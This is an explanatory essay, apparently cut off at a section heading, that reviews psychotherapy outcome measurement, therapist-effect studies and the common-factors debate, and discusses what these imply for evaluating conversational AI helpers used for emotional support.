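# What research on therapist effects and common factors implies for judging conversational AI helpers

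## How therapy outcomes are measured, and three meanings of "the helper barely matters"

Psychotherapy treats mental health problems by psychological means, mostly through conversation between a client and a trained therapist. Its many forms include cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits, interpersonal therapy, which works on a client's relationships, and psychodynamic therapy, which descends from Freud's work. For about fifty years, researchers have run trials to find out whether these treatments help, whether it matters which one a client gets, and whether it matters who delivers it. Some of their findings are disappointing for anyone who believes in a special technique or a gifted healer, and it is easy to reduce them to the slogan "the helper barely matters".

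Millions of people now talk about their distress with software, so the slogan can also be applied to AI helpers. An AI helper is any conversational AI system that people use for emotional support or therapy, whether or not its maker built it for that. What the researchers measured determines whether the slogan implies that an AI helper with good average results is safe enough, or that the choice between systems matters little.

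### Scores, spread and effect size

Researchers measure therapy outcomes mostly with questionnaires. On a common one for depression, the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), people rate how often in the past two weeks they have been bothered by each of nine symptoms, such as having little interest or pleasure in doing things. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies manual* (2018) requires therapists in England's public therapy service to give the PHQ-9 and a matching anxiety scale at every session.

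The manual also warns about the limits of such scales. A scale that tracks ordinary depression well can still be bad at predicting suicide. One PHQ-9 question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, but standard risk questions predict suicide very poorly when clinicians use them alone. Of the people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide, clinicians had rated four in five as "low risk" at the last contact.

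Researchers summarise many clients' scores with a mean and a measure of spread. If four clients score 9, 9, 19 and 19, their mean is 14 and each score is 5 points away from it. The variance is the average of the squared distances from the mean, here 25, and the standard deviation (SD) is its square root, 5 points. Variance is useful because statisticians can split it into parts and estimate how much is associated with the client, the therapist or measurement error.

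An effect size expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. *Does baseline severity interact with the effects of psychotherapy for depression?*, by Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues, computes it in the usual way, as Hedges' g. This is the control group's average score after treatment minus the therapy group's, divided by the pooled standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If the therapy group averages 10 points after treatment, the control group averages 13.5, and the pooled standard deviation is 5, then g is about 0.7.

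That would be a respectable effect, but the two groups would still overlap a great deal. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the treated clients would end up more depressed than the average untreated client. We also can't tell from g which clients got better and which got worse.

### When one client's change is real

To measure change in an individual, researchers mostly use the reliable change index, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax devised. They estimate how far a score could move through measurement error alone and count only larger changes.

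The ingredient that needs explaining is reliability, a number between 0 and 1. It is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people; the rest is noise from careless answers, a bad night and the like. The noise in a single score therefore has a variance of SD² × (1 − reliability). A change is one score minus another, each with its own noise, and the two noise variances add up. That doubles the variance and multiplies its square root by √2. Since 95% of a bell-shaped distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, the threshold is:

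$$\text{smallest reliable change} = 1.96 \times SD \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

*Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, which describes a Swedish trial, gives the PHQ-9 a test-retest reliability of 0.84. This is the correlation between scores when the same people answer twice. Assuming a standard deviation of 5 points, the typical noise in one score is 5 × √(1 − 0.84) = 2 points. The noise in the difference between two scores is about 2.8 points, and multiplying that by 1.96 for 95% confidence gives 5.5. Because PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, a client's score has to change by at least 6 points to exceed this threshold.

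The English service also uses 6 points. According to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*, it counts a fall of 6 or more as reliable improvement and a rise of 6 or more as reliable deterioration. But the threshold depends on which estimate of reliability researchers use. Those who lack a test-retest figure may substitute Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the nine answers are with one another. With the alpha of 0.89 from one primary care sample, the same calculation gives 4.6, or 5 in whole points.

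This index has three limits as a measure of harm. First, by design, noise alone will classify about 25 of every 1,000 unchanged clients as deteriorated, so a small deterioration rate may reflect no real deterioration. Second, clients who start near either end of the scale have too little room to change. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy* points out that a client who starts at 5 or below cannot show reliable improvement, because their score cannot fall by the required 6 points. Likewise, a client who starts at 22 or above cannot show reliable deterioration, however much worse they get. Third, the index does not identify the cause of a change. A client whose score rises by 8 after a bereavement counts as deteriorated, whether the therapy was good or bad.

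Reliable change is also different from recovery, which means crossing a clinical threshold. A client whose score falls from 24 to 14 has improved reliably but is still moderately depressed, while a fall from 9 to 8 crosses one published threshold and so counts as success. Much of the confusion about success rates comes from mixing up the two measures.

### Trials and routine records

Randomized controlled trials, one of the two main sources of evidence about therapy outcomes, are the clearest test of whether therapy causes a change. Researchers randomly assign clients to therapy or to a control condition, such as a waiting list or the care they would have received anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them at the end is evidence that the therapy caused it.

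But therapy trials are small. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* (Plessen, Karyotaki and colleagues, 2023) collected 415 depression trials, with a median of 67 participants. If a treatment seriously harmed one client in 200, a trial with 33 people in the therapy group would record no such case about 85% of the time. Pooling trials in a meta-analysis (a joint statistical analysis of many studies) makes the average more precise, but it cannot recover what the original papers left out. Cuijpers and colleagues note that an analysis like theirs cannot examine therapists' competence or experience.

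Routine-practice data are the records that services collect as they work. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) reports 1.17 million referrals that started treatment in the year and 674,683 that completed a course, with 50.1% moving to recovery. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors* (2026) reports that 68.5% of the referrals that finished a course in June 2026 showed reliable improvement. With this much data, researchers can compare hundreds of therapists and detect outcomes too rare for any trial to pick up.

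Outcome scores don't show how the same people would have fared without treatment. Depression often lifts by itself, and people tend to seek help when they feel at their worst. In the trials that Cuijpers and colleagues pooled, 39% of clients in therapy halved their symptoms, but so did 19% of those in the control groups. The scores also miss what happens to clients after they drop out, because a service measures change from the first score to the last one it has. Clients are not assigned to therapists at random either, so a therapist who takes the most severe cases will look worse than a colleague who does not.

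### How well therapy works on average

Therapy works on average. In *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025) combined 1,029 trials on twelve problems and found effects from g = 0.32 for psychosis to 1.25 for phobias, with 0.73 for depression. Cuijpers and colleagues found an effect of 0.77 for depression across 387 trials. Part of the measured benefit comes from weak comparison groups, because people on a waiting list tend to do worse than people in ordinary care.

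The bigger worry is publication bias. If journals and researchers favour positive results, small trials reach print mainly when chance has inflated their effects, and the pooled average comes out too high. Plessen and colleagues tested how much such problems matter by running 4,281 different meta-analyses on their 415 trials, one for each defensible combination of data and method. A conventional analysis of all the trials gave g = 0.72. A correction method with the name PET-PEESE gave 0.18 on average. This method plots each effect against its standard error, fits a line, and reads off the effect that a trial of perfect precision would have. (The contrast is a little unfair, since 0.18 is an average over 591 analyses of different subsets. The matching average for the conventional method is 0.66.)

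In 2026, *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?*, a post on the research credibility blog Replication Index, disputed the low figure. It argues that small trials may have larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as more intensive treatment or a waiting-list control, and that PET-PEESE treats all such differences as bias. In a reanalysis of a separate, smaller set of trials, several methods that directly model the selection of results gave estimates between 0.45 and 0.53.

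The argument is sound, and Plessen and colleagues themselves say that the method may overcorrect, but the reanalysis is weaker. Its author first removed imprecise trials, non-Western trials, five trials with odd features and the few trials with negative results. Removing the negative results can only raise the average. The supposed sign of bias halved after the author adjusted for control group, country and type of therapy, but it was still nearly twice its standard error, so the reanalysis does not rule out bias.

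Three other corrections by Cuijpers and colleagues gave 0.38, 0.45 and 0.65, which are better evidence for a middle figure. Half a standard deviation is a reasonable working estimate. With an SD of 5, that is 2.5 points on the PHQ-9, less than half the change a single client must show for it to count as reliable.

### The kinds of AI helper and their users

The systems differ in purpose. Therapy chatbots, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, are designed to deliver something like a treatment. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built for everyday tasks, but people also bring their troubles to them. Companion apps offer conversation for its own sake. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) divides companion apps into companions proper, such as Replika, where the user talks to one customised character,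 and platforms such as Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to. These categories overlap in practice, since people also use companion characters as therapists.

Estimates of how many adults use AI for emotional support vary widely. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. The share ranged from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a figure of 53.6% from a George Mason University survey of 507 adults. Pew's figure is the safer one for adults, because the George Mason survey had a sample a tenth the size and asked about a much broader use, managing "stress, anxiety, or other mental health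 needs".

The RAND Corporation found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, up from 13.1% a year earlier. RAND estimates that this is roughly 8.2 million people, most of whom had told nobody (Washington Times, 2026). A harm that affected one in 10,000 of them would affect about 820 people. Users of general assistants don't fill in a PHQ-9 before each conversation, so researchers don't accumulate the kind of records that let them compare therapists in England.

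### Three claims in one slogan

"The helper barely matters" can mean that the type of therapy makes little difference to average outcomes. Psychologists call this claim the dodo bird verdict, and they test it with trials that compare one therapy with another. Cuijpers (2026), in *Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders*, states a version of it: for most disorders, there is no evidence that CBT, the best-studied therapy, is more effective than the others. For chatbots, the claim would be that one with a CBT script and one that mostly listens get similar average results.

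"The helper barely matters" can also mean that it matters little which therapist a client sees. The relevant measure is the therapist effect, the share of the variation in client outcomes associated with which therapist a client saw. To estimate it, researchers need many therapists with many clients each, and some way to adjust for differences in the clients each therapist sees. Knowing that different brands of therapy have similar average outcomes doesn't tell researchers how much therapists differ. Two therapies could both lower PHQ-9 scores by 4 points on average while, within each, some therapists' clients improve by 7 points and others' by 1. For AI helpers, the closest counterpart is a difference in client outcomes between models, or between versions of the same model.

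Finally, "the helper barely matters" can mean that it matters little whether the helper is a human or a machine. The direct way to test this is a trial that randomly assigns clients to one or the other. The average effects of psychotherapy can't replace such a trial, because most of that evidence comes from treatment that involved a person. Cuijpers and colleagues excluded self-help programs without any human contact because earlier work had found them significantly less effective.

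Comparing what therapists and chatbots say does not show which of them helps clients more. Scholich gave 17 licensed therapists and several chatbots the same two scripted scenarios. On average, the therapists asked the client to elaborate 6.6 times and made 3 suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. These differences are large, but the scenarios were fictional, so there were no client outcomes to measure.

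## How much therapists differ in their results

Two clients who see the same therapist tend to have slightly more similar outcomes than two clients who see different therapists. Researchers measure therapist effects by the size of this similarity. If it is zero, a client's score does not depend on which therapist they get, and the larger it is, the more the therapist matters.

### Separating therapists from clients

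To measure the resemblance, researchers use a multilevel model, a regression that separates variation between clients from variation between the therapists who treat them. In its simplest form, the outcome of client *i*, who sees therapist *j*, is a sum of three terms:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here β₀ is the average outcome across all therapists, and *u* is how far one therapist's clients typically depart from it. The last term, *e*, is how far a single client departs from what is typical for that therapist. It takes in everything else, such as the client's illness, their luck, their job and the measurement error in the questionnaire. The model assumes that *u* and *e* are unrelated, so their variances add up to the total. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the therapists' share of that total:

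$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{therapist variance}}{\text{therapist variance} + \text{client variance}}$$

The ICC is the correlation between the outcomes of two clients of the same therapist. These outcomes correlate only because the clients share *u*. An ICC of 0.05 is a therapist effect of 5%.

Even if therapists were equally good, their clients' average outcomes would differ by chance. In a clinic where each such therapist saw ten clients and client outcomes had a standard deviation of 6 points, the therapists' averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. A multilevel model allows for this chance variation and counts only the remainder as therapist variance.

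Researchers also have to decide whether to treat the therapists in a study as a fixed set or as a random sample from a population. With a fixed set, they learn only whether these particular therapists differed from one another. Treating them as a random sample lets researchers estimate how much therapists vary in that population, and only this estimate applies to therapists outside the study. According to Wampold and Brown, in *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists*, the fixed approach also tends to overstate how much of the variation in outcomes is due to therapists. Unless researchers correct for chance differences between therapists, they count them as real, and the error is larger when each therapist has fewer clients.

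The random approach needs many therapists, though, and they have to resemble those the researchers want to generalise to. Five chatbots in a comparison are closer to a fixed set. Researchers can rank those five but learn little about the next version of any of them.

### What 5.8% means in one English service

Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, applied the model to one site of England's public therapy service. Their sample was 4,034 clients who scored above the clinical cut-off on the PHQ-9 and had 2 to 20 sessions of CBT or counselling. Each of the 61 therapists saw at least 20 of these clients. The outcome measure was the fall in PHQ-9 score between the first session and the last.

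The researchers first adjusted for case mix, meaning differences in the clients whom therapists see. Unemployed, non-white and more anxious clients improved less. Clients who started out more depressed improved more, partly because they had further to fall. After this adjustment, the average therapist's clients improved by 7.8 points. The variance between therapists was 2.117 and the variance between clients of the same therapist was 34.641:

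$$\text{ICC} = \frac{2.117}{2.117 + 34.641} = 0.058$$

The therapist effect was 5.8%. The standard error of the therapist variance was about 0.5, so the true effect could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

The 5.8% share makes the differences between therapists look small because it compares variances, which are in squared points. In ordinary points, the standard deviation is 1.5 between therapists and 5.9 between clients. If therapists' results follow a bell curve, 95% of therapists have clients who improve by an average of 5.0 to 10.7 points. Clients of a therapist one standard deviation above the mean improve by 2.9 points more, on average, than clients of a therapist one standard deviation below it. That is slightly more than the 2.5 points that therapy probably adds over the control conditions in trials.

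The same difference is easy to miss in a single client. On these figures, if you picked one client at random from each of those two therapists, the better therapist's client would have improved more only about 64% of the time. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the question is about one client or everyone a therapist treats.

Saxon and colleagues then sorted the therapists into three groups by estimating how far each therapist departed from the average and checking whether the 95% confidence interval included zero. Recovery here means reliable improvement plus a final score below the clinical cut-off.

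| Therapists, compared with the average | Number | Clients | Mean improvement on the PHQ-9 | Mean recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly below | 10 | 543 | 4.2 points | 25.6% |
| Not distinguishable | 43 | 2,958 | 6.8 points | 46.4% |
| Significantly above | 8 | 533 | 9.9 points | 63.7% |

These differences are large, but they exaggerate the true ones because the researchers picked the groups by their results. A therapist gets into the top group partly through skill and partly through a lucky run of clients, and the luck won't repeat. The group averages also aren't adjusted for case mix. The variance estimate allows a rough correction. If therapists' true results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best 13% and the worst 16% should differ by about 4.6 points, compared with 5.7 points in the table.

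### Whether good therapists stay good

A better check is to rank therapists by their results with some of their clients and then compare them on the rest. Wampold and Brown did this with an American managed care company's records of 6,146 clients and 581 therapists in independent practice. They ranked the therapists on their earlier clients and compared the top and bottom quarters on their later ones.

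Among the 483 therapists with at least six clients, 32% of the top quarter's later clients improved reliably, against 25% of the bottom quarter's. Among the 73 therapists with at least 18 clients, the figures were 35% and 22%. The average improvement of the top quarter's later clients was about twice that of the bottom quarter's. Therapists who had done well therefore went on doing well, though the gap is much narrower than the one between 64% and 26% in the English table. (Part of that is because quarters are less extreme than the groups in the table, and the two services used different questionnaires.)

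The gap was wider for therapists with more clients because a ranking on a few clients is mostly noise. The reliability of a therapist's average over *n* clients is:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{n \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (n-1) \times \text{ICC}}$$

With an ICC of 0.05, the reliability of a therapist's average outcome is 0.14 for three clients and 0.32 for nine. The average reflects the therapist as much as chance only at 19 clients. Rankings from small caseloads would therefore change a lot from year to year even if every therapist's skill stayed the same. A service that dismissed its lowest-ranked therapist based on ten clients would often dismiss the wrong person.

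### Why estimates range from 0.2% to 29%

Several reviews have put the average therapist effect at 5% or somewhat more. Johns, Barkham and colleagues (2019) summarize the earlier ones in *A systematic review of therapist effects*. In 1991, Paul Crits-Christoph and colleagues found an average of 8.6% across 27 treatment groups. In 2013, Scott Baldwin and Zac Imel found an average of 5% across 46 studies that treated therapists as a random sample, with about 3% in trials and 7% in routine care. Johns and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 2012 to 2016 and also found an average of about 5%. But the individual estimates ranged from 0.2% to 29%, and they decided against a meta-analysis because the studies differed so much.

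Much of the spread comes from small samples. The typical study in Baldwin and Imel's review had nine therapists, and a variance estimated from nine people is very imprecise. Johns and colleagues found that studies with more therapists tended to report smaller therapist effects (a rank correlation of −0.67). They also saw signs that researchers had over-reported large effects from small samples. The 29% figure came from a trial in which ten therapists treated pregnant women who used drugs. When the researchers left out one therapist, the effect disappeared.

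The same thing can happen in a comparison of therapies. In *Patterns of therapist variability*, Saxon and Barkham (2012) recall an early report that CBT worked better for depression than a psychodynamic therapy. The difference later turned out to come from one therapist's poor results with the psychodynamic therapy.

An ICC is a ratio of variances, so the same value can arise when many therapists differ slightly or when one is far worse than the rest. The difference matters for safety, but readers can't tell from the ICC alone which case applies.

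Small samples can also hide a real effect. *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites* (Petter, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) estimated the therapists' share at 1.1% in a German trial for chronic depression. The trial had 79 therapists but only 255 clients, about three each, and the interval around the estimate runs from 0.0% to 8.1%. That range includes both no therapist effect and one larger than the usual 5%.

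The estimate also depends on which clients each therapist sees. In the American records, therapists accounted for 7.8% of the variance in clients' final scores. When Wampold and Brown adjusted for clients' initial scores, the share fell to about 5%, because some therapists had seen clients who were more distressed to begin with. They could not adjust for income or education, because the records included neither.

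Therapists also seem to differ more with clients who are worse off, an effect that no adjustment for severity removes. Saxon and Barkham analyzed the records of 10,786 clients and 119 therapists in British primary care. The therapist effect was 6.6% for clients of average severity, but it rose from 1% for the mildest cases to 10% for the most severe. In 1974 the psychologist David Ricks compared two therapists who had treated disturbed adolescents. Four of one therapist's 15 clients developed schizophrenia as adults, compared with 11 of the other's 13, and the two therapists had behaved most differently with the most disturbed clients. This is very weak evidence because it covers only two therapists and clients weren't randomly assigned to them, but the larger samples are consistent with this pattern.

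The differences between settings are also consistent with this. In the review by Johns and colleagues, the average therapist effect, weighted by number of clients, was 3.1% in university counselling centres, 5.1% in primary care and 13.0% in specialist services. The specialist figure is the least reliable because it comes from two small studies.

The therapist effect also grows with the length of treatment. In the English service, it was 2% for clients who had two sessions and around 40% for those who had twenty. The 40% figure is uncertain because only 4% of clients had more than 16 sessions. Saxon and colleagues also suspect that a long course of therapy is partly a sign of a difficult case, because therapists there needed approval for extra sessions. Still, if the same holds for AI helpers, differences between systems would be hardest to see in short test conversations with mildly distressed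 users.

### The same trial with two answers

The best-known dispute concerns the Treatment of Depression Collaborative Research Program, a large trial by the US National Institute of Mental Health that compared CBT, interpersonal therapy and an antidepressant, among other conditions. In 2006 two teams reanalysed its data with multilevel models. Kim, Wampold and Bolt found that therapists accounted for about 8% of the variance in outcomes, but Elkin, Falconnier and colleagues found little or no therapist effect.

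Ali, Littlewood and colleagues (2014), in *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions*, attribute the disagreement between Kim's and Elkin's teams to their different statistical models. Kim's team used a two-level model that grouped clients by therapist, and looked only at scores before and after treatment. Elkin's team added a third level, which grouped repeated scores by client, and looked at change over time.

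Adding a third level for sessions lowers the therapists' share of the variance almost automatically, because the total then includes each client's variation from session to session. In Ali and colleagues' three-level model of PHQ-9 scores, the standard deviations are 0.57 points between therapists, 4.24 between clients and 3.72 between sessions. Squaring these to get variances puts the therapists' share at 1.0%. It would be 1.8% without the session-to-session variance.

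That could explain why one team found a smaller share than the other, but not a gap as large as 8% versus almost nothing. More likely, the trial was too small to settle the matter. Stephen Soldz, who commented on the dispute, recommended at least 30 therapists with at least 30 clients each, which Saxon and Barkham consider unachievable for most trials. Elkin's team concluded that researchers should turn to very large samples from routine care. Studies of those samples have mostly found an effect, as Kim's team did, but one closer to 5% than 8%.

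Ali and colleagues found little difference between 38 practitioners in Leeds who offered 1,376 clients brief, low-intensity help, such as guided self-help and supported computer courses. Therapist effects were between 0% and 1.3%, and no practitioner differed significantly from the average. The results were much the same in a two-level model and in models that adjusted for initial severity, which contradicts Johns and colleagues' suggestion that the low figure reflects the three-level model and a failure to control for initial severity. But researchers who studied the same kind of practitioner elsewhere in England found effects of 6% to 7% in one service and 9% to 11% across six clinics. It is unclear why such similar services differ so much.

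### Whether standardization makes therapists more alike

The practitioners in Leeds used shared materials and were closely supervised, which Ali and colleagues think may have made their results more alike. Crits-Christoph and colleagues had earlier found some support for this idea, with smaller therapist effects in trials where therapists followed a treatment manual. The idea is relevant to AI helpers because software can be far more uniform than any group of therapists.

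*Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (2024), by Mehta and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether therapists' results differ less when therapy is more standardized. It reanalysed data from 254 clients and 59 therapists in a Dutch trial. Depressed clients were randomly assigned to CBT, which followed a fixed plan for each session, or to a psychodynamic therapy that left more to the therapist's judgement. Differences between therapists accounted for 2% to 6% of the variance in clients' outcomes in CBT, depending on the outcome measure, and 10% to 16% in psychodynamic therapy.

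The two therapies had similar average results, but the clients in psychodynamic therapy may have depended much more on whom they got.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The difference was statistically significant only for depression as rated by clinicians (16% against 2%), and not for either questionnaire that clients filled in. Each therapist had about four clients. The two groups of therapists also differed in profession, since all the CBT therapists were psychologists and two thirds of the psychodynamic therapists were psychiatrists or training to become one. Therapist effects can also be large when therapy follows a fixed plan. Johns and colleagues include a study of manual-based CBT for chronic fatigue syndrome in which therapists accounted for 21% of the variance.

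Internet-delivered CBT is even more standardized. Clients work through online lessons, and a therapist supports them by phone or message. *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression* (Feliciano, Staples and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,145 clients and 44 therapists at MindSpot, a national online clinic in Australia. All clients got the same core content in five lessons. In earlier research at the clinic, therapists spent an average of 111 minutes per client over the whole course.

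The therapists accounted for 1.4% of the variance in depression scores at the end of treatment and 1.5% of the variance in anxiety scores. They accounted for less than 1% of the variance in whether clients halved their symptoms and 2.3% in whether clients finished the lessons. Clients of the most successful therapist had a 52% chance of halving their depression score, compared with 40% for clients of the least successful therapist, although these two figures are again the extremes of a ranking.

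Even these small effects are uncertain. About a third of the end-of-treatment scores were missing, and Feliciano and colleagues estimated them statistically. When they repeated the analysis without these estimates, therapists no longer differed significantly in how much their clients' symptoms changed. Two earlier trials of internet-delivered CBT had found no therapist effect, but one had only ten therapists and the other only eight.

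The study can't show whether the uniform lessons made the therapist effect small, because several other differences would also shrink it. The therapists had little contact with each client, went through the same training and had weekly supervision. Their clients were also less ill than those in the English service, with an average PHQ-9 score of 12 at the start against 17.

A small therapist effect also doesn't show that a treatment is good. As Johns and colleagues point out, it means only that results vary less from one therapist to another, whether those results are good or bad. If the online lessons had a harmful flaw, it would affect the clients of all 44 therapists and leave the therapist effect unchanged. This limit is more serious for AI helpers. If everyone in a study talks to the same version of the same model, the variance between helpers is zero by definition, whether the model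 is excellent or dangerous. Researchers could tell which only by comparing it with other systems or with no system.

### What makes some therapists better

The model makes the simplifying assumption that each therapist has one fixed level of success. In *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy*, Coyne, Constantino and colleagues (2025) pooled five trials in which the same therapists had given both CBT and a psychodynamic therapy for depression. The 30 therapists treated 492 clients. On average, the two therapies did about equally well, and therapists accounted for 4.8% of the variance. But 14 of the therapists (47%) did better with one therapy than the other by at least 0.2 standard deviations, 11 of them with CBT. The largest gap was 0.65 standard deviations.

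Each therapist had about eight clients in each therapy, so the results for individual therapists are rough. The trials also may not have assigned clients to therapists at random. The analysis does support the broader point that a therapist's success depends partly on which therapy they are using. Other research suggests that some of a therapist's success is general. In the review by Johns and colleagues, therapists whose clients did well in one area of life tended to have clients who did well in others.

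The qualifications that clients can look up are poor guides to a therapist's results. In the American records, Wampold and Brown found that therapists' age, gender, degree and years of practice did not explain why some had better results. The therapist effect was 5.1% before they accounted for these characteristics and between 4.9% and 6.0% afterwards. The therapists had 21 years of experience on average, so the comparison was mainly between experienced and very experienced people. But a study that followed therapists over time, included in the review by Johns and colleagues, found that their results got very slightly worse as they gained experience, with wide variation between individuals. Petter and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet established any therapist characteristic, including experience, as a robust predictor of outcome.

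Studies in the review offer some more promising leads, linking better results to therapists' resilience and mindfulness, to the time they spend deliberately practising their skills, and to supervisors' judgements that the therapists handle clients' avoidance well and build strong relationships. These findings come from small groups of therapists (17 in the study of deliberate practice), and supervisors may have based their judgements partly on how the clients fared.

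A performance test avoids that problem. In 2009 Timothy Anderson and colleagues showed 25 therapists video clips of actors playing difficult clients and asked them to respond as they would in a session. Raters scored the responses for qualities such as warmth, empathy and persuasiveness. These scores predicted how much the therapists' real clients improved, while the therapists' own reports of their social skills did not. This is better evidence than a correlation with credentials, because the test measures what therapists do when a conversation becomes hard. But Johns and colleagues recommend a sample of at least 50 therapists, so a service would need a larger study before using such a test to choose staff.

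## Whether different therapies work equally well, and what follows if they do

The qualities that Anderson's raters scored, such as warmth and persuasiveness, are what psychologists call common factors, meaning features that all therapies share. Others are a relationship with the therapist, an explanation of the problem and an expectation of getting better. Specific factors are techniques particular to one therapy, such as exposure, in which clients face what they fear, or testing negative thoughts in CBT. Many psychologists think common factors produce most of the benefit of therapy, largely because rival therapies seem to get similar results.

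Applied to software, this view leads to a tempting argument:

1. Established therapies have about equal average results.
2. Treatments with equal results work through what they share.
3. So common factors do the work, and specific techniques add little.
4. So any helper that supplies the common factors will do as well as a therapist.

The evidence gets weaker with each step.

### From the dodo to the meta-analysis

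The American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig reasoned this way in 1936, before the trials. He observed that practitioners of psychoanalysis, persuasion and even Christian Science could all point to cures, although their theories contradict one another. He suspected that therapists were crediting the wrong causes, and that their methods had more in common than their theories did. His epigraph was the Dodo's ruling on a race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*: "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes". The claim that therapies work equally well on average is called the dodo bird verdict after this line.

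Rosenzweig himself argued only that every therapy had some successes, which would be true even if one cured 10% of its clients and another 60%. In 1975 Lester Luborsky and colleagues tallied the results of controlled comparisons between therapies and found that most were ties. But small trials usually end in a tie even when one therapy is better. Two years later Mary Smith and Gene Glass pooled effect sizes instead and found negligible differences between broad classes of therapy. Their estimates came from separate studies that compared each therapy with a control group, so a therapy could look good because its researchers had picked an easier problem or a questionnaire that tended to show more improvement.

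Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997), in *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies*, tried to make the race fairer. They searched six journals from 1970 to 1995 for trials that compared therapies directly, and they admitted only "bona fide" treatments, meaning those intended to be therapeutic. Since they could not read other researchers' intentions, they set these conditions:

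- The therapist had at least a master's degree, met the client, developed a relationship with them and tailored the treatment to them. This ruled out taped instructions and any protocol that ran the same way whatever the client did.
- The problem was one for which people might reasonably seek therapy.
- At least two of four things were true: the article cited an established approach, it described the therapy in terms of psychological processes, the therapists used a manual, or the article identified the active ingredients with citations.

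The restriction matters because researchers often compare a favoured therapy with one that nobody expects to work. Laska, Gurman and Wampold describe a trial of CBT for people traumatised by car accidents in *Expanding the Lens of Evidence-Based Practice in Psychotherapy*. The therapists in the comparison group gave little advice and avoided encouraging clients to drive. If a client asked about a journey, they told the client to listen to their body. If CBT does better than that treatment, we learn little about how it would compare with a therapy that people expect to work.

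Wampold and colleagues then had to choose a sign for each difference. If CBT beats a psychodynamic therapy by 0.3 standard deviations, the difference is +0.3 or −0.3, depending on which therapy is subtracted from the other. They first assigned the signs at random and looked at the spread of the differences. If some therapies are really better than others, large differences should appear more often than they would by chance. Across 277 comparisons, the spread was slightly smaller than chance alone would produce.

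They also averaged the sizes of the differences, ignoring which therapy did better, and got at most 0.21. This must be an overestimate, because any two groups differ a little by chance, and those chance differences add to the average. The true average difference is therefore between 0 and 0.21, or at most about one point on the PHQ-9. The differences were no larger in later, presumably better trials, or between therapies that experts had rated as dissimilar.

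This is good evidence about the average across many pairs of therapies, but weaker evidence about any one pair. Behavioural and cognitive therapies were overrepresented, and Wampold and colleagues warn against concluding that all therapies work equally well for all disorders. They call the treatments comparable but not interchangeable, because a particular client may still do better with one of them.

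### The contextual model

Wampold went on to develop an explanation for the ties, the contextual model. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019), in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, consider it the best-developed theory of common factors. In this model, the client and therapist first form a basic bond, without which they can't work together. After that, therapy helps in three ways:

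- **The real relationship.** The client has a genuine connection with someone who cares, which may be healing in itself, especially for people with few good relationships.
- **Expectation.** The therapist explains how the problem arose and what can be done about it, and this gives the client hope.
- **Healthy actions.** The techniques of the therapy get the client to do something beneficial, such as repairing a friendship or thinking in a more helpful way.

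Techniques matter in the contextual model too, because they make the explanation credible and prompt the client to act. Wampold disagrees with what he calls the medical model, in which each technique repairs the particular fault that causes a disorder, as exposure is supposed to extinguish a learned fear. If he is right, many different techniques will work, provided that the client accepts the reasoning behind them. Wampold and Zac Imel, quoted in *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions*, add that the therapist must believe in the treatment, and that the client must believe the therapist understands them and has the expertise to help.

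According to Laska and colleagues, the common-factors view requires more than a kind listener, though people often misunderstand this. They list five necessary ingredients: an emotionally charged bond, a confiding setting, an explanation of the distress, the client's acceptance of that explanation as a way forward, and procedures that lead the client to do something helpful. Supportive counselling without an explanation lacks several of these. Wampold and Imel (2015) likewise report in *What Do We Know about Psychotherapy?* that unstructured treatments seem less effective.

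These conditions make the theory more plausible but also harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute almost any defeat to an ingredient the losing therapy lacked. Laska and colleagues make the same complaint about their opponents, who tend to blame poor delivery when a favoured technique doesn't win. In one trial, 3% of couples had divorced four years after an insight-oriented marital therapy, compared with 38% after a behavioural one. An advocate of the behavioural therapy replied that its therapists had neglected empathy and hope, which are common factors. Such excuses are sometimes correct, but they deserve little weight unless researchers specify in advance what would prove them wrong.

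### Whether average results are equal

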